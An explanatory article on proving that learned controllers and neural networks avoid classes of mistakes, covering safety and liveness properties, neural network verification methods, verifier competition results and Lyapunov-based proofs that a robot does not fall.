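# Proving that learned robots and translation systems avoid particular kinds of mistakes

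## What does it mean to prove that a learned system avoids a class of mistakes?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a machine or program behaves as its designers require. Engineers have used it on computer chips, compilers and the cores of operating systems, where people wrote every rule that the system follows. A learned system's behaviour comes instead from parameters, often millions of numbers, that a training procedure has fitted to data or adjusted by trial and error. Today such a system is usually a neural network, which turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs.

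For most learned systems, nobody can write down in full what correct behaviour would be, so there is no complete definition against which to prove the system correct. To define walking well, an engineer would have to settle questions of speed, energy and smoothness, and decide what the robot should do on a wet staircase. Correct translation is also hard to define, because two competent translators will translate the same paragraph differently and both be right. Some kinds of mistake are much easier to define, such as a walking robot falling, a vehicle hitting something, or a translation program producing an ungrammatical sentence.

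These mistakes differ in how precisely they can be defined. A collision can be defined geometrically, as an overlap between the space the vehicle occupies and the space something else occupies. The definition of a fall depends on convention. One engineer might say that a robot has fallen when its torso drops below half a metre, another that it has fallen when anything except its feet touches the ground. A robot that crouches under a table has fallen by the first definition but not the second. Grammaticality has no agreed complete definition for a language such as English, so a proof about it has to use a stand-in.

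### Why testing does not settle the question

The ordinary way to find out whether a system makes a mistake is to try it. Take a tiny neural network with one input x, between 0 and 1, that computes

f(x) = 1000 × [max(0, x − 0.500) − 2 × max(0, x − 0.501) + max(0, x − 0.502)]

and suppose that any output above 0.5 counts as a mistake. A tester who tries 0.00, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.00 runs 101 tests and gets 0 every time. At x = 0.501 the output is 1. The spike is 0.002 wide, and nothing in the 101 results hints at it.

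A finer grid would find the spike here, but finer grids soon become impractical. A robot with 12 joint sensors, each with 1,000 possible readings, has 10³⁶ possible inputs. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 10²⁷ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe. Lamport described the same difficulty in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), observing that when several programs run at once, their steps can interleave in too many orders to test them all. In *Safe AI for CPS*, a 2018 review of proof methods for software that controls physical machines, Fulton and Platzer judged it infeasible to establish even statistical safety for self-driving cars by testing.

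### The four parts of a guarantee

The claim "This robot is provably safe" is too vague to check. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, name two building blocks of any formal method: a model, which describes how the system behaves, and a specification, which describes what its designers require. For learned systems, it helps to be more specific. A guarantee must name the system, the inputs or environments covered, the property that should hold, and whether it holds in every case or, with a stated confidence, in all but a stated fraction of cases.

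Researchers who verify neural networks state the problem in nearly this form. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) defines the task as deciding whether a property P holds for a network F at every point in a set of inputs X. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the common special case, in which every input from one set must produce an output in another.

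A proof about a network by itself can show that the steering command never exceeds ten degrees. Proving that the car never leaves its lane requires more, because that also depends on tyres, road and wind, and because each command changes what the network will measure next. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes the surroundings in the statement to be proved: from every starting state in a given set, a controller operating in a given environment produces only runs that satisfy the specification. The controller and its physical surroundings together form a closed loop.

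Filled in for the three examples, with numbers chosen only for illustration, the parts look like this.

| | Walking robot | Vehicle | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Trained controller and the physical robot | Trained driving policy and a model of the car's motion | Translation network and the procedure that picks each word |
| Conditions covered | Five-minute walks drawn at random from a stated mix of terrain | Straight road, one stationary obstacle, speeds up to 20 m/s | Every input of up to 100 words |
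| Property | The torso stays at least 0.5 m above the ground | The car never touches the obstacle | Every finished output belongs to the set of sentences that a given grammar allows |
| Strength | At most 1 walk in 1,000 violates the property, with 99% confidence | Every case | Every case |

A change to any cell makes a different claim. The vehicle's guarantee says nothing about 21 m/s, and nothing about a pedestrian who moves.

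### Safety and liveness

Lamport sorted properties into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. These generalise two older notions from the study of single programs: that a program never stops with a wrong answer, and that it eventually stops. "Safety" here is a technical term that need not involve physical harm, so "the output is never negative" is a safety property.

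Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, repeating the last state forever if the run stops, and a property as the set of acceptable sequences. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation gives a run in P. If a car hits a wall in the twelfth second, for example, the violation happens at that moment, and no later driving makes the run collision-free. P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that gives a run in P. For example, a car that must eventually reach the airport can still do so after standing in the driveway for an hour.

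"Reach the airport" is a liveness property, but "reach the airport within 40 minutes" is a safety property, because a violation is visible and final once the fortieth minute has passed. In practice, adding a deadline often turns a vague requirement into one that a finite run can refute.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "Drive to the airport without hitting anything" combines a safety property, never colliding, with a liveness property, arriving. A proof of the safety property alone is useful, but a car that never leaves the driveway also satisfies it. The translator's grammar property is also a safety property, and a program that never finishes a sentence satisfies it.

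Safety and liveness call for different proofs. The standard tool for safety is an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that no single step can break. Lamport's example is a buffer with room for b messages. The buffer starts empty, one program adds a message only when the buffer holds fewer than b, and another removes one only when the buffer is not empty. Each step keeps the number of messages between 0 and b, so the condition always holds, and the proof never has to follow a long run. For liveness, *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977) describes one method, which is to attach a whole number to each state and show that every step lowers the number until the program reaches its goal. Because a whole number cannot keep falling for ever, the program must eventually get there.

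Pnueli's paper is also where the usual notation has its roots. He proposed reasoning about programs with a logic of time, built around invariance (a condition holds throughout) and eventuality (one situation is sure to follow another). In linear temporal logic, as engineers now write it, the vehicle's two requirements are

□ ¬collided  and  ◇ at_goal

The words "collided" and "at_goal" stand for facts that are true or false in each state. The sign ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and". The box □ means "now and at every later moment", and the diamond ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The full requirement for the trip is □ ¬collided ∧ ◇ at_goal, which means that the robot never collides and eventually reaches its goal.

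Requirements for robots involve measured quantities and clock time. Manganaris and colleagues describe an extension, signal temporal logic, that handles these by adding thresholds and time intervals. With h for the height of the torso in metres, "the robot does not fall during a five-minute walk" becomes □[0,300] (h ≥ 0.5), where the interval is in seconds. The logic also measures the margin by which a run satisfies the formula. If the torso's lowest height is 0.62 m, the margin is 0.12 m. A margin near zero means that the robot came close to falling.

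### Formal and statistical guarantees

A formal guarantee is a proof that the property holds in every case the stated assumptions cover. Lamport reserves the word "formal" for a proof so detailed that a computer can check it. A statistical guarantee rests on sampled trials and bounds how often the property fails. The robot's guarantee in the table is statistical. It allows for some falls, and the bound itself may be wrong. 99% confidence means that if testers repeated the whole test many times, at most about one repetition in a hundred would produce a false bound. The bound also applies only to walks drawn in the same way as the sampled ones.

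Fulton and Platzer argue for covering every case unless a probabilistic answer is enough for the purpose. They point out that a disturbance that occurs only 5% of the time should not be ignored, because it may still occur during a long drive. If each of 100 independent trips has a 5% chance of the disturbance, the chance of encountering it at least once is above 99%.

But "every case" means every case in the model. If the equations for the car leave out ice, the proof does too, whereas trials on an icy road would include it. Manganaris and colleagues expect probabilistic guarantees to suit unstructured real-world settings, where certainty about future events is almost never available. The two types of guarantee shouldn't be ranked by strength alone, because a formal guarantee about a poor model can be worth less than a statistical one from good trials.

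Falsification, a third activity that resembles both, is a deliberate search for a run that breaks the property. It finds many faults, but as Manganaris and colleagues note, a search that finds none does not show that the system is correct. Such a search also does not bound the failure rate, because the runs were not sampled at random. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers falsification alongside the estimation of failure probabilities and keeps formal methods separate.

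### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that searches for a proof. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. A guarantee requires soundness but not completeness. A sound but incomplete verifier will sometimes return "don't know" for a property that holds.

The spiky network from earlier shows how this happens. Its output never exceeds 1, so the property "the output never exceeds 2" is true. A crude verifier might bound each of the three terms separately over the whole range of x. The first term lies between 0 and 500, the second between −998 and 0, and the third between 0 and 498, so the sum cannot exceed 998. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation ignores that all three terms share the same x and largely cancel.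 The verifier must therefore answer "don't know". If it cuts the range into 1,000 equal slices and repeats the calculation on each, the bound is at most 2 everywhere, which proves the property. *FAME* (2026) also attributes the "don't know" answers of such methods to bounds that enclose the true values too loosely.

Exact methods avoid the problem but can be slow. Verifying a neural network is NP-hard in general, so every known exact method can need time that grows exponentially with the size of the verification task. Typical cases can be easier than the worst case, and verifiers have improved greatly, but in 2025 *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* still described networks of more than a few million neurons as a challenge.

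Users also can't assume that a verifier is sound, because verifiers are programs and have bugs. When a verifier reports a proof and nobody can find a counterexample, the proof may be correct or the counterexample may just be hard to find. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the report of an annual contest between verifiers, includes a test set called SoundnessBench that addresses this problem. Every property in it is false, and its designers hid the counterexamples to some of them from the usual search methods. A verifier that reports a proof of any of these properties very likely has a bug.

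### Three ways to get a guarantee

Engineers can check a finished system, build the system so that the mistake cannot occur, or guard it while it runs. The running example in Fulton and Platzer, a car approaching a fixed obstacle on a straight road, illustrates all three approaches. The property to prove is that the car stays behind the obstacle, even though an unpredictable disturbance may add up to d to its acceleration. If the brakes slow the car at rate B, a car at speed v may need a distance of up to v²/(2(B − d)) to stop. At 20 m/s, with B = 6 m/s² and d = 1 m/s², that is 40 metres.

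To check a finished system, the engineer trains a network to choose the acceleration and then uses a verifier to determine whether any permitted starting state leads to a collision. The advantage is that training is unrestricted. However, the network may be too large for the verifier, and if the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineer has to retrain the network with no assurance that the next version will do better.

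Designing a system so that it cannot make the mistake provides the guarantee before the system first runs. In formal synthesis, the automatic version of this approach, a program generates the controller from the specification, so that the controller is correct by construction. The car's controller would have no option to accelerate when there is too little room. A similar translator would choose each word only from those that could come next in some grammatical sentence. The designer must be able to express the rule in a form that the construction method can use, and the system can do only what that method allows.

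A guard checks each action as it comes, without changing the learned policy. In Fulton and Platzer's method, Justified Speculative Control, a small monitor checks whether the car could still stop in time after accelerating until its next chance to react. If full acceleration is 2 m/s² and the reaction time is half a second, in the worst case the car covers 10.4 metres, reaches 21.5 m/s and then needs 46.2 metres to brake, a total of 56.6 metres. At a distance of 50 metres, the monitor therefore removes "accelerate" from the policy's choices and leaves "brake". The proof covers only the monitor and the equations of motion, so the network can be of any size. The guarantee holds only as long as those equations are accurate. A second monitor compares them with the car's observed motion, and when they disagree the guarantee no longer holds.

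Simpler monitors only detect trouble and halt the machine so that a person can intervene. That can work for a car, which is usually safer stopped. A two-legged robot that freezes mid-stride falls over, so its guard needs a recovery movement that keeps it upright.

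## How can a property of a trained neural network be proved?

The simplest thing to verify is a network by itself, without the robot or vehicle it controls. This means proving that every input in a set X gives an output in a set Y. Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. The property is proved if they show that no counterexample exists.

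A controller with two artificial neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Let x measure how far a robot leans forward, and let u be the command to its motor, where negative values push the robot back:

u = 1 − ReLU(2x + 1) + ReLU(2x − 1)

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a common building block of neural networks. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For leans between −0.5 and 0.5, the formula gives u = −2x. Beyond that range the command stays at 1 or −1, as it would for a motor of limited strength.

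Suppose that X contains every lean from 0.2 to 0.6 and that an engineer wants to prove two claims. The sign claim is that u is always below 0, so the motor never pushes the robot further over. The strength claim is that u is never above −0.3, so the motor always pushes back at least that hard. Both claims are true because u runs from −1 to −0.4 over this range. A graph would show this for a network with one input, but nobody could inspect a graph for a network with thousands of inputs, so a verifier has to work from the formula.

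### Active and inactive units

A ReLU is active when its input z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, in which case it outputs 0. Each behaviour is linear, so once the verifier has fixed the behaviour of every unit, the whole network becomes one linear formula. Linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear equations and inequalities, can then check the property quickly, even with thousands of variables.

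For leans from 0.2 to 0.6, the unit ReLU(2x + 1) receives values between 1.4 and 2.2, so it is always active. The unit ReLU(2x − 1) receives values between −0.6 and 0.2, so it can be active or inactive. When it is inactive, x is at most 0.5 and u = −2x, which lies between −1 and −0.4. When it is active, x is at least 0.5 and u = −1. Both claims hold in both cases, which completes the proof.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases to check, so n units can give 2ⁿ linear problems. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) reported in *Reluplex* that earlier dedicated tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single layer of 10 to 20 hidden units. They tested their own tool on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, for which 2ⁿ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

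Most of the methods below are designed to avoid checking all those cases. A unit whose input keeps the same sign throughout X is stable and needs no split, so the difficulty depends more on the number of unstable units than on the total. The Relusplitter test set contains networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

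### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic, which the crude verifier used on the spiky network, bounds a network's output with the least computation. It calculates a lower and an upper bound for every unit, one layer at a time. Here is the calculation for the controller.

- ReLU(2x + 1) lies between 1.4 and 2.2.
- ReLU(2x − 1) lies between 0 and 0.2.
- u therefore lies between 1 − 2.2 + 0 = −1.2 and 1 − 1.4 + 0.2 = −0.2.

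This proves the sign claim, because −0.2 is below 0, but not the strength claim, because −0.2 is above −0.3. The controller could reach −0.2 only if x were 0.2 in one unit and 0.6 in the other, which is impossible. The spiky network's bound was too loose for the same reason. In a deep network the error also builds up, since each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide.

Cutting X into pieces also helps here. For x from 0.2 to 0.5, the unit ReLU(2x − 1) is always inactive, and the same calculation gives u between −1 and −0.4. For x from 0.5 to 0.6, it gives u between −1.2 and −0.8. The upper bound over both pieces is therefore −0.4, which also proves the strength claim. The lower bound of −1.2 is still too loose, but neither claim depends on it.

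### Linear relaxation

A verifier can compute better bounds by tracking how each unit depends on the input. An unstable ReLU has a graph that bends within its input range. The verifier can replace this graph with two straight lines, one never below it and one never above it. This is called a linear relaxation. Carrying the lines from layer to layer, in place of plain numbers, is called linear bound propagation.

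In the controller only ReLU(2x − 1) needs the treatment. It equals 0 at x = 0.2 and 0.2 at x = 0.6, and the straight line through those two points, 0.5x − 0.1, never falls below the bent graph between them. The other unit is exactly 2x + 1. Substituting both gives

u ≤ 1 − (2x + 1) + (0.5x − 0.1) = −1.5x − 0.1

which is highest at x = 0.2, where it equals −0.4. Linear relaxation thus proves the strength claim without any splitting, because the terms in x now partly cancel, as they do in the real network.

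The lower line can be any line α(2x − 1) with α between 0 and 1, since all of these stay at or below the ReLU. Setting α = 0 gives a lower bound on u of −1.2, no better than interval arithmetic, while α = 1 gives −1, the true minimum. A large network has a slope to choose at every unstable unit, and the best slope for each depends on all the others. The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, making many small changes that each improve the final bound. Its calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, so they run well on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the latest annual contest between verifiers, includes the team's description of the method.

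Other tools in the contest, including CORA and PyRAT, pass a geometric shape called a zonotope through the network. A zonotope also records how quantities vary together, which avoids much of the looseness that comes from giving each quantity its own interval.

### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation can't prove every true claim. If we widen X to all leans from −1 to 1, both units become unstable. On this wider X, u never exceeds 1, but linear relaxation can't prove even that u never exceeds 1.1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2, and the best choice of lines gives 1.25.

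Branch and bound combines relaxation with case splitting. The verifier bounds the whole problem first. If the bound is too loose, it splits the problem in two, bounds each half separately, and continues only with the halves that remain open. Here one split is enough:

- If ReLU(2x + 1) is inactive, x is at most −0.5. The other unit must then be inactive too, and u is exactly 1.
- If ReLU(2x + 1) is active, x is at least −0.5. The upper line for the other unit becomes (2x + 1)/3, which gives u ≤ 1 − ⅔(2x + 1). That is at most 1.

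Neither half exceeds 1.1, so the proof is finished, even though ReLU(2x − 1) is still unstable in the active half. Good relaxations save work by proving large groups of cases at once, without listing them. For ReLU networks, branch and bound can also be complete, because if every relaxation fails, the verifier eventually fixes every unit as active or inactive, leaving only linear problems.

A verifier can split the input range instead of a unit. This works well when the network has few inputs. One set of networks in the contest has up to 67 million parameters per network but only two inputs, and several tools decided every property in that set. But a small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each one once would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on smaller problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

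The choice of which unit to split first also matters a great deal, as does the information the verifier keeps from failed combinations. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, uses a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. When a combination of active and inactive units leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the choices responsible and never tries them together again.

### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

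Two older exact methods use a general type of solver. Katz and colleagues started from the simplex algorithm, the classic procedure for linear programming. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repeatedly adjusts values outside their permitted range, until all of them fit or it can show that no set of values will. It can't represent a ReLU, because a ReLU has a bend and so isn't linear.

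Reluplex, the resulting algorithm, gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and lets them disagree for a while. A disagreement is one more thing to repair. To test the strength claim on leans from 0.2 to 0.6, it would look for an input with u of at least −0.3. A simplified version of the search might run like this:

1. Since 2x + 1 is always positive, the solver marks that unit as active. If b is the output variable of the other unit, u = b − 2x.
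2. The solver tries x = 0.2 and b = 0.1, which gives u = −0.3 and satisfies every linear condition.
3. The trial breaks the ReLU condition, because 2x − 1 is −0.6 and b should be 0. Setting b to 0 lowers u to −0.4, which is out of range. Raising x to 0.55 makes b correct but lowers u to −1.
4. After repeated failures, the solver splits on this unit. The inactive case gives u = −2x, at most −0.4. The active case gives u = −1. Neither reaches −0.3, so there is no counterexample.

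Reluplex postpones the split in step 4 as long as it can. In experiments, Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore or discard many ReLUs, which reduced the search space by a factor of ten or more.

Mixed-integer programming is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable d that is 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU is inactive or active. Write z for the input 2x − 1, which lies between −0.6 and 0.2, and a for the output. Four inequalities then describe the unit exactly:

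a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ 0.2d,  a ≤ z + 0.6(1 − d)

With d = 0, the third inequality forces a to be 0, and the second allows only inputs of 0 or less. With d = 1, the second and fourth force a to equal z. The numbers 0.2 and 0.6 come from the bounds on z, so the encoding needs some bound propagation first.

The encoding is closely related to linear relaxation. If the solver lets d take any value between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities combine into a ≤ 0.25z + 0.15, which is the earlier upper line, 0.5x − 0.1, written in terms of z. Mixed-integer solvers start from such a relaxation and then branch on d. Tighter bounds on z bring the relaxation closer to the real ReLU and reduce the branching needed, so the α,β-CROWN team uses its own bounds in this encoding, though only for smaller networks.

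### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but finding one is, in the worst case, as hard as solving any problem whose answers are quick to check, including large logic puzzles.

The second part holds because a network can encode a puzzle that asks whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. For example, the inputs a, b and c could be 1 for true and 0 for false, with "a or b or not c" as one condition. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when c is true and a and b are false, which is the only way to break the condition, and otherwise outputs 0. With one such unit per condition, the outputs add up to 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, the network can also compute ReLU(a)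 − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and add up the same expression for every input. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both sums 0, so a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to solve every such puzzle quickly. Nobody has found an algorithm that does this, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on all ReLU networks. But this limit concerns only the worst case, and it does not apply to incomplete methods such as interval arithmetic.

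The contest includes a test set called SAT ReLU, made by turning random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables into networks in this way. Such puzzles are the textbook example of an NP-complete problem, yet four tools decided all 100 instances.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Each instance in the contest consists of one network, one property and a time limit. For image classifiers, the property is usually that no small change to the pixels alters the label. The tools run on rented machines of about the same price. Most time limits range from 20 seconds to a few minutes, so a tool might settle an undecided instance if given more time.

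*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. The main track had 16 test sets, and α,β-CROWN won, deciding 2,575 instances. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the main track grew to 24 test sets with 467 networks and 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, deciding 3,164 instances (94%). The test sets changed between the two years, so the totals don't measure progress.

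The 94% also somewhat overstates what the field can do. Nearly a third of the instances come from one set, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without that set, the winner's share is 91%. Instances count as decided even when the property turned out to be false. The table gives the winner's results on a selection of the 2026 sets.

| Test set | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
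|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ViT | Small vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | Image classifier with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual image classifier | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
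| VGG16 | Convolutional image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Apart from safeNLP, the largest network has the best record in this table, and the smaller transformers have the worst. The choice of properties partly explains this. Some of the 18 properties of VGG16 allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units stable. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT sets, however, exclude instances that a basic version of linear bound propagation could already prove.

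Architecture matters too, because a transformer multiplies computed quantities by one another and uses smooth curves as well as bends. Splitting a ReLU at its bend makes each half exactly linear, but the pieces of a smooth curve stay curved however many times a verifier splits it. The ViT networks are heavily simplified, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For these networks, the property allows each colour value to change by at most 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale.

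Certified training can make a network easier to verify by rewarding tight bounds on its outputs as well as right answers. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on them for up to 1,000 seconds per property. One network classified 83.5% of the test photographs correctly. The verifier proved that for 66.0% of the test photographs, the classification was correct and would stay correct if each colour value changed by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and the proved share was 35.5%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 verification attempts ran out of time.

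### Wrong answers from verifiers

Ladner and colleagues report that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. Not all of these are false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that writes them out. The winner's one penalised answer came on SoundnessBench, a set of problems with hidden counterexamples, designed to expose faulty verifiers.

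These counts are only a lower limit on the errors, because the organisers rarely know the right answer in advance and accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the ViT set, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while the contest's winner reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks. But the set's designers had removed nearly all instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave seven wrong answers on a different set of 72 instances. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence that all 200 properties are true.

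SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the extremes, and reports a property as true if the range of outputs it has seen includes no violation. Its developer says that such answers are unsound. It still scored full marks on two test sets in 2026. In 2025 the organisers counted 55 wrong answers from it when they checked counterexamples exactly, and 437 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding.

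Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, had no recorded errors. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so how a verifier was written is a poor guide to whether its answers are right. A better safeguard would be for each verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program could check it. The organisers name this as a long-term goal but don't yet require it. Even a correct proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* addresses this problem for networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

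### The distance to current robot policies

The networks in the contest's control problems are much smaller than its image classifiers. One set of problems contains safety certificates for nine control tasks, in networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Another set concerns the stability of a simulated flying robot and uses a network with 275 parameters. Two tools decided all 80 instances in the flying robot set, and no other tool decided more than nine.

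Robot policies built on large transformers are much larger than these networks. OpenVLA, an openly released policy that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, has about seven billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGG16 and 90,000 times as many as the larger ViT network. Parameter count is an imperfect measure of difficulty, as the VGG16 result shows, but the other differences also suggest that a proof would be harder. Such a policy takes in full camera images, and an engineer would want a property to hold for all the scenes the robot might meet, which is a far larger set than the slight alterations of one photograph.

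Diffusion policies add a further difficulty because they start with random numbers and run a network several times to refine those numbers into a movement. A proof would have to cover every possible random start and follow the bounds through every pass, and the bounds get looser each time.

According to Manganaris and colleagues, the complexity that makes these policies useful also limits confidence in them. For larger networks and inputs, NNV, a verification tool from Vanderbilt University, offers a method based on sampled runs, which scales better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

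## Can a learned controller be proved to keep a robot from falling?

The two-neuron controller from the previous section always pushes against the lean, but the robot's motor has limited strength, so a robot that leans too far will still fall. To find out how far the robot can lean and still recover, an engineer has to combine the controller with equations for the robot's motion.

The simplest useful model has one equation:

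dx/dt = x + u

x is the lean, dx/dt is the rate at which it changes, and u is the motor command. The x on the right represents the effect of gravity, which tips the robot faster the further it leans. For leans of up to 0.5 in either direction, the controller gives u = −2x, so dx/dt = −x and the robot straightens up. For larger forward leans, the command stays at −1, so dx/dt = x − 1.

### Lyapunov functions

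Upright, x = 0, is an equilibrium, meaning that the system stays there unless something disturbs it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to the equilibrium. "The robot does not fall" can then be stated mathematically as the claim that the state stays in a given region around upright and returns to upright after any push that leaves it inside that region. A robot with a larger region of attraction can survive harder pushes, and *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (Wang and Fazlyab, 2024) describes the size of this region as a margin of robustness.

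The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which gives every state a number, much as height describes a marble rolling in a bowl. It must meet three conditions:

- V is 0 at the equilibrium.
- V is above 0 everywhere else in the region.
- V decreases along every run, except at the equilibrium itself.

Nobody has to follow any runs to check the third condition, because the equations of motion give the rate at which V changes at each state. For V = x², that rate is 2x(x + u). With the two-neuron controller it takes these values:

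| Size of the lean | Rate of change of V | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.5 | −2x² | Returns to upright |
| 0.8 | −0.32 | Returns to upright |
| Exactly 1 | 0 | Hangs in balance between motor and gravity |
| 1.1 | 0.22 | Falls |

V decreases for every lean between 0 and 1, so the robot recovers from all of them. From a lean of 0.8, the robot takes about 0.9 units of time to get back to 0.5, and after that the lean halves every 0.7 units.

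In this example, the robot falls from a lean of 1.1 whatever the controller does, because even the strongest command, −1, leaves the lean growing at a rate of at least 0.1. Retraining the network can't help, though a stronger motor would. This conclusion depends on the motor's limit. A failed Lyapunov proof alone wouldn't show that the robot falls, because a different V might have worked.

Describing a real robot's state takes more than one number. A robot that leans only slightly but is tipping forward quickly may lean much further before it recovers, and hit something on the way. Chang, Roohi and Gao note in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) that the three conditions alone allow such excursions. The remedy is to choose a threshold c so that all states with V ≤ c lie inside the region where the conditions hold. V never rises there, so no run that starts below the threshold can cross it. If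 none of those states counts as a fall, the proof shows that the robot never falls, which is a safety property, and that it keeps moving back towards upright.

### Training a controller and its proof together

For the two-neuron controller, V = x² was easy to guess. For harder systems, researchers train a second neural network to serve as V, usually at the same time as the controller. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) describe the usual loop in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. A learner proposes a controller and a V, and a verifier searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions. The learner adds any counterexample to its training data and tries again, until the verifier finds none or time runs out.

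Suppose the learner first proposes the weak controller u = −0.5x, with V = x², for leans of up to 1.2. The verifier might return the counterexample x = 0.3, where V rises at a rate of 0.09. The learner then proposes a stronger controller, the one with two neurons. The verifier returns x = 1.1, a counterexample that no training can remove. Once the engineer reduces the region to leans of up to 0.9, the verifier finds no counterexample and the proof is complete.

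Chang and colleagues train the networks on sampled states. At each state, a penalty measures how far V is below 0 and how fast it is rising, and another penalty applies if V isn't 0 at the equilibrium. A penalty of zero on the samples doesn't prove that the conditions hold between them, so a solver called dReal searches the whole region for states that break a condition. dReal allows a small numerical tolerance, so it sometimes returns a state that doesn't really break one. This is harmless because the state becomes another training example. When dReal reports that no counterexample exists, the result is reliable.

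The search leaves out a small area around the equilibrium, where V and its rate of change are both so close to 0 that numerical errors could exceed them. The proof therefore shows that the robot gets close to upright, but not that it settles there. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) calls this a common limitation and proposes a method that avoids it. The limitation matters little for preventing falls as long as the area is small, since a robot that sways slightly hasn't fallen.

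### From two dimensions to eight

Researchers have used this approach mainly on standard test systems. One is a pendulum that stands upright on its pivot and needs constant correction, much like a balancing robot. A system's number of dimensions is the number of quantities that describe its state.

| Work | System | Dimensions | Certified region | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Conditions hold within a radius of 6 | 0.6 |
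| | Vehicle following a path | 2 | Conditions hold within a radius of 0.8 | 0.2 |
| | Two-link balancing robot | 4 | Conditions hold within a radius of 0.5 | 458 |
| | Hovering ducted fan | 6 | Larger than for a standard linear controller | 51 |
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | Larger than for the earlier methods compared | 33 s |
| | Vehicle following a path | 2 | Larger than for the earlier methods compared | 39 s |
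| | Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | Plotted, no size stated | 94 s |
| | Quadrotor moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Plotted, no size stated | 1.1 hours |
| | Same type of quadrotor, guided by lidar | 8 | Plotted, no size stated | 8.9 hours |

Chang and colleagues give no unit for their times, which are presumably in seconds. V was a neural network, but the controller was almost always a simple linear formula. For the ducted fan and the two-link robot, they slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) say that the method had difficulty beyond two dimensions, and they cite reports of errors and of results that others could not reproduce.

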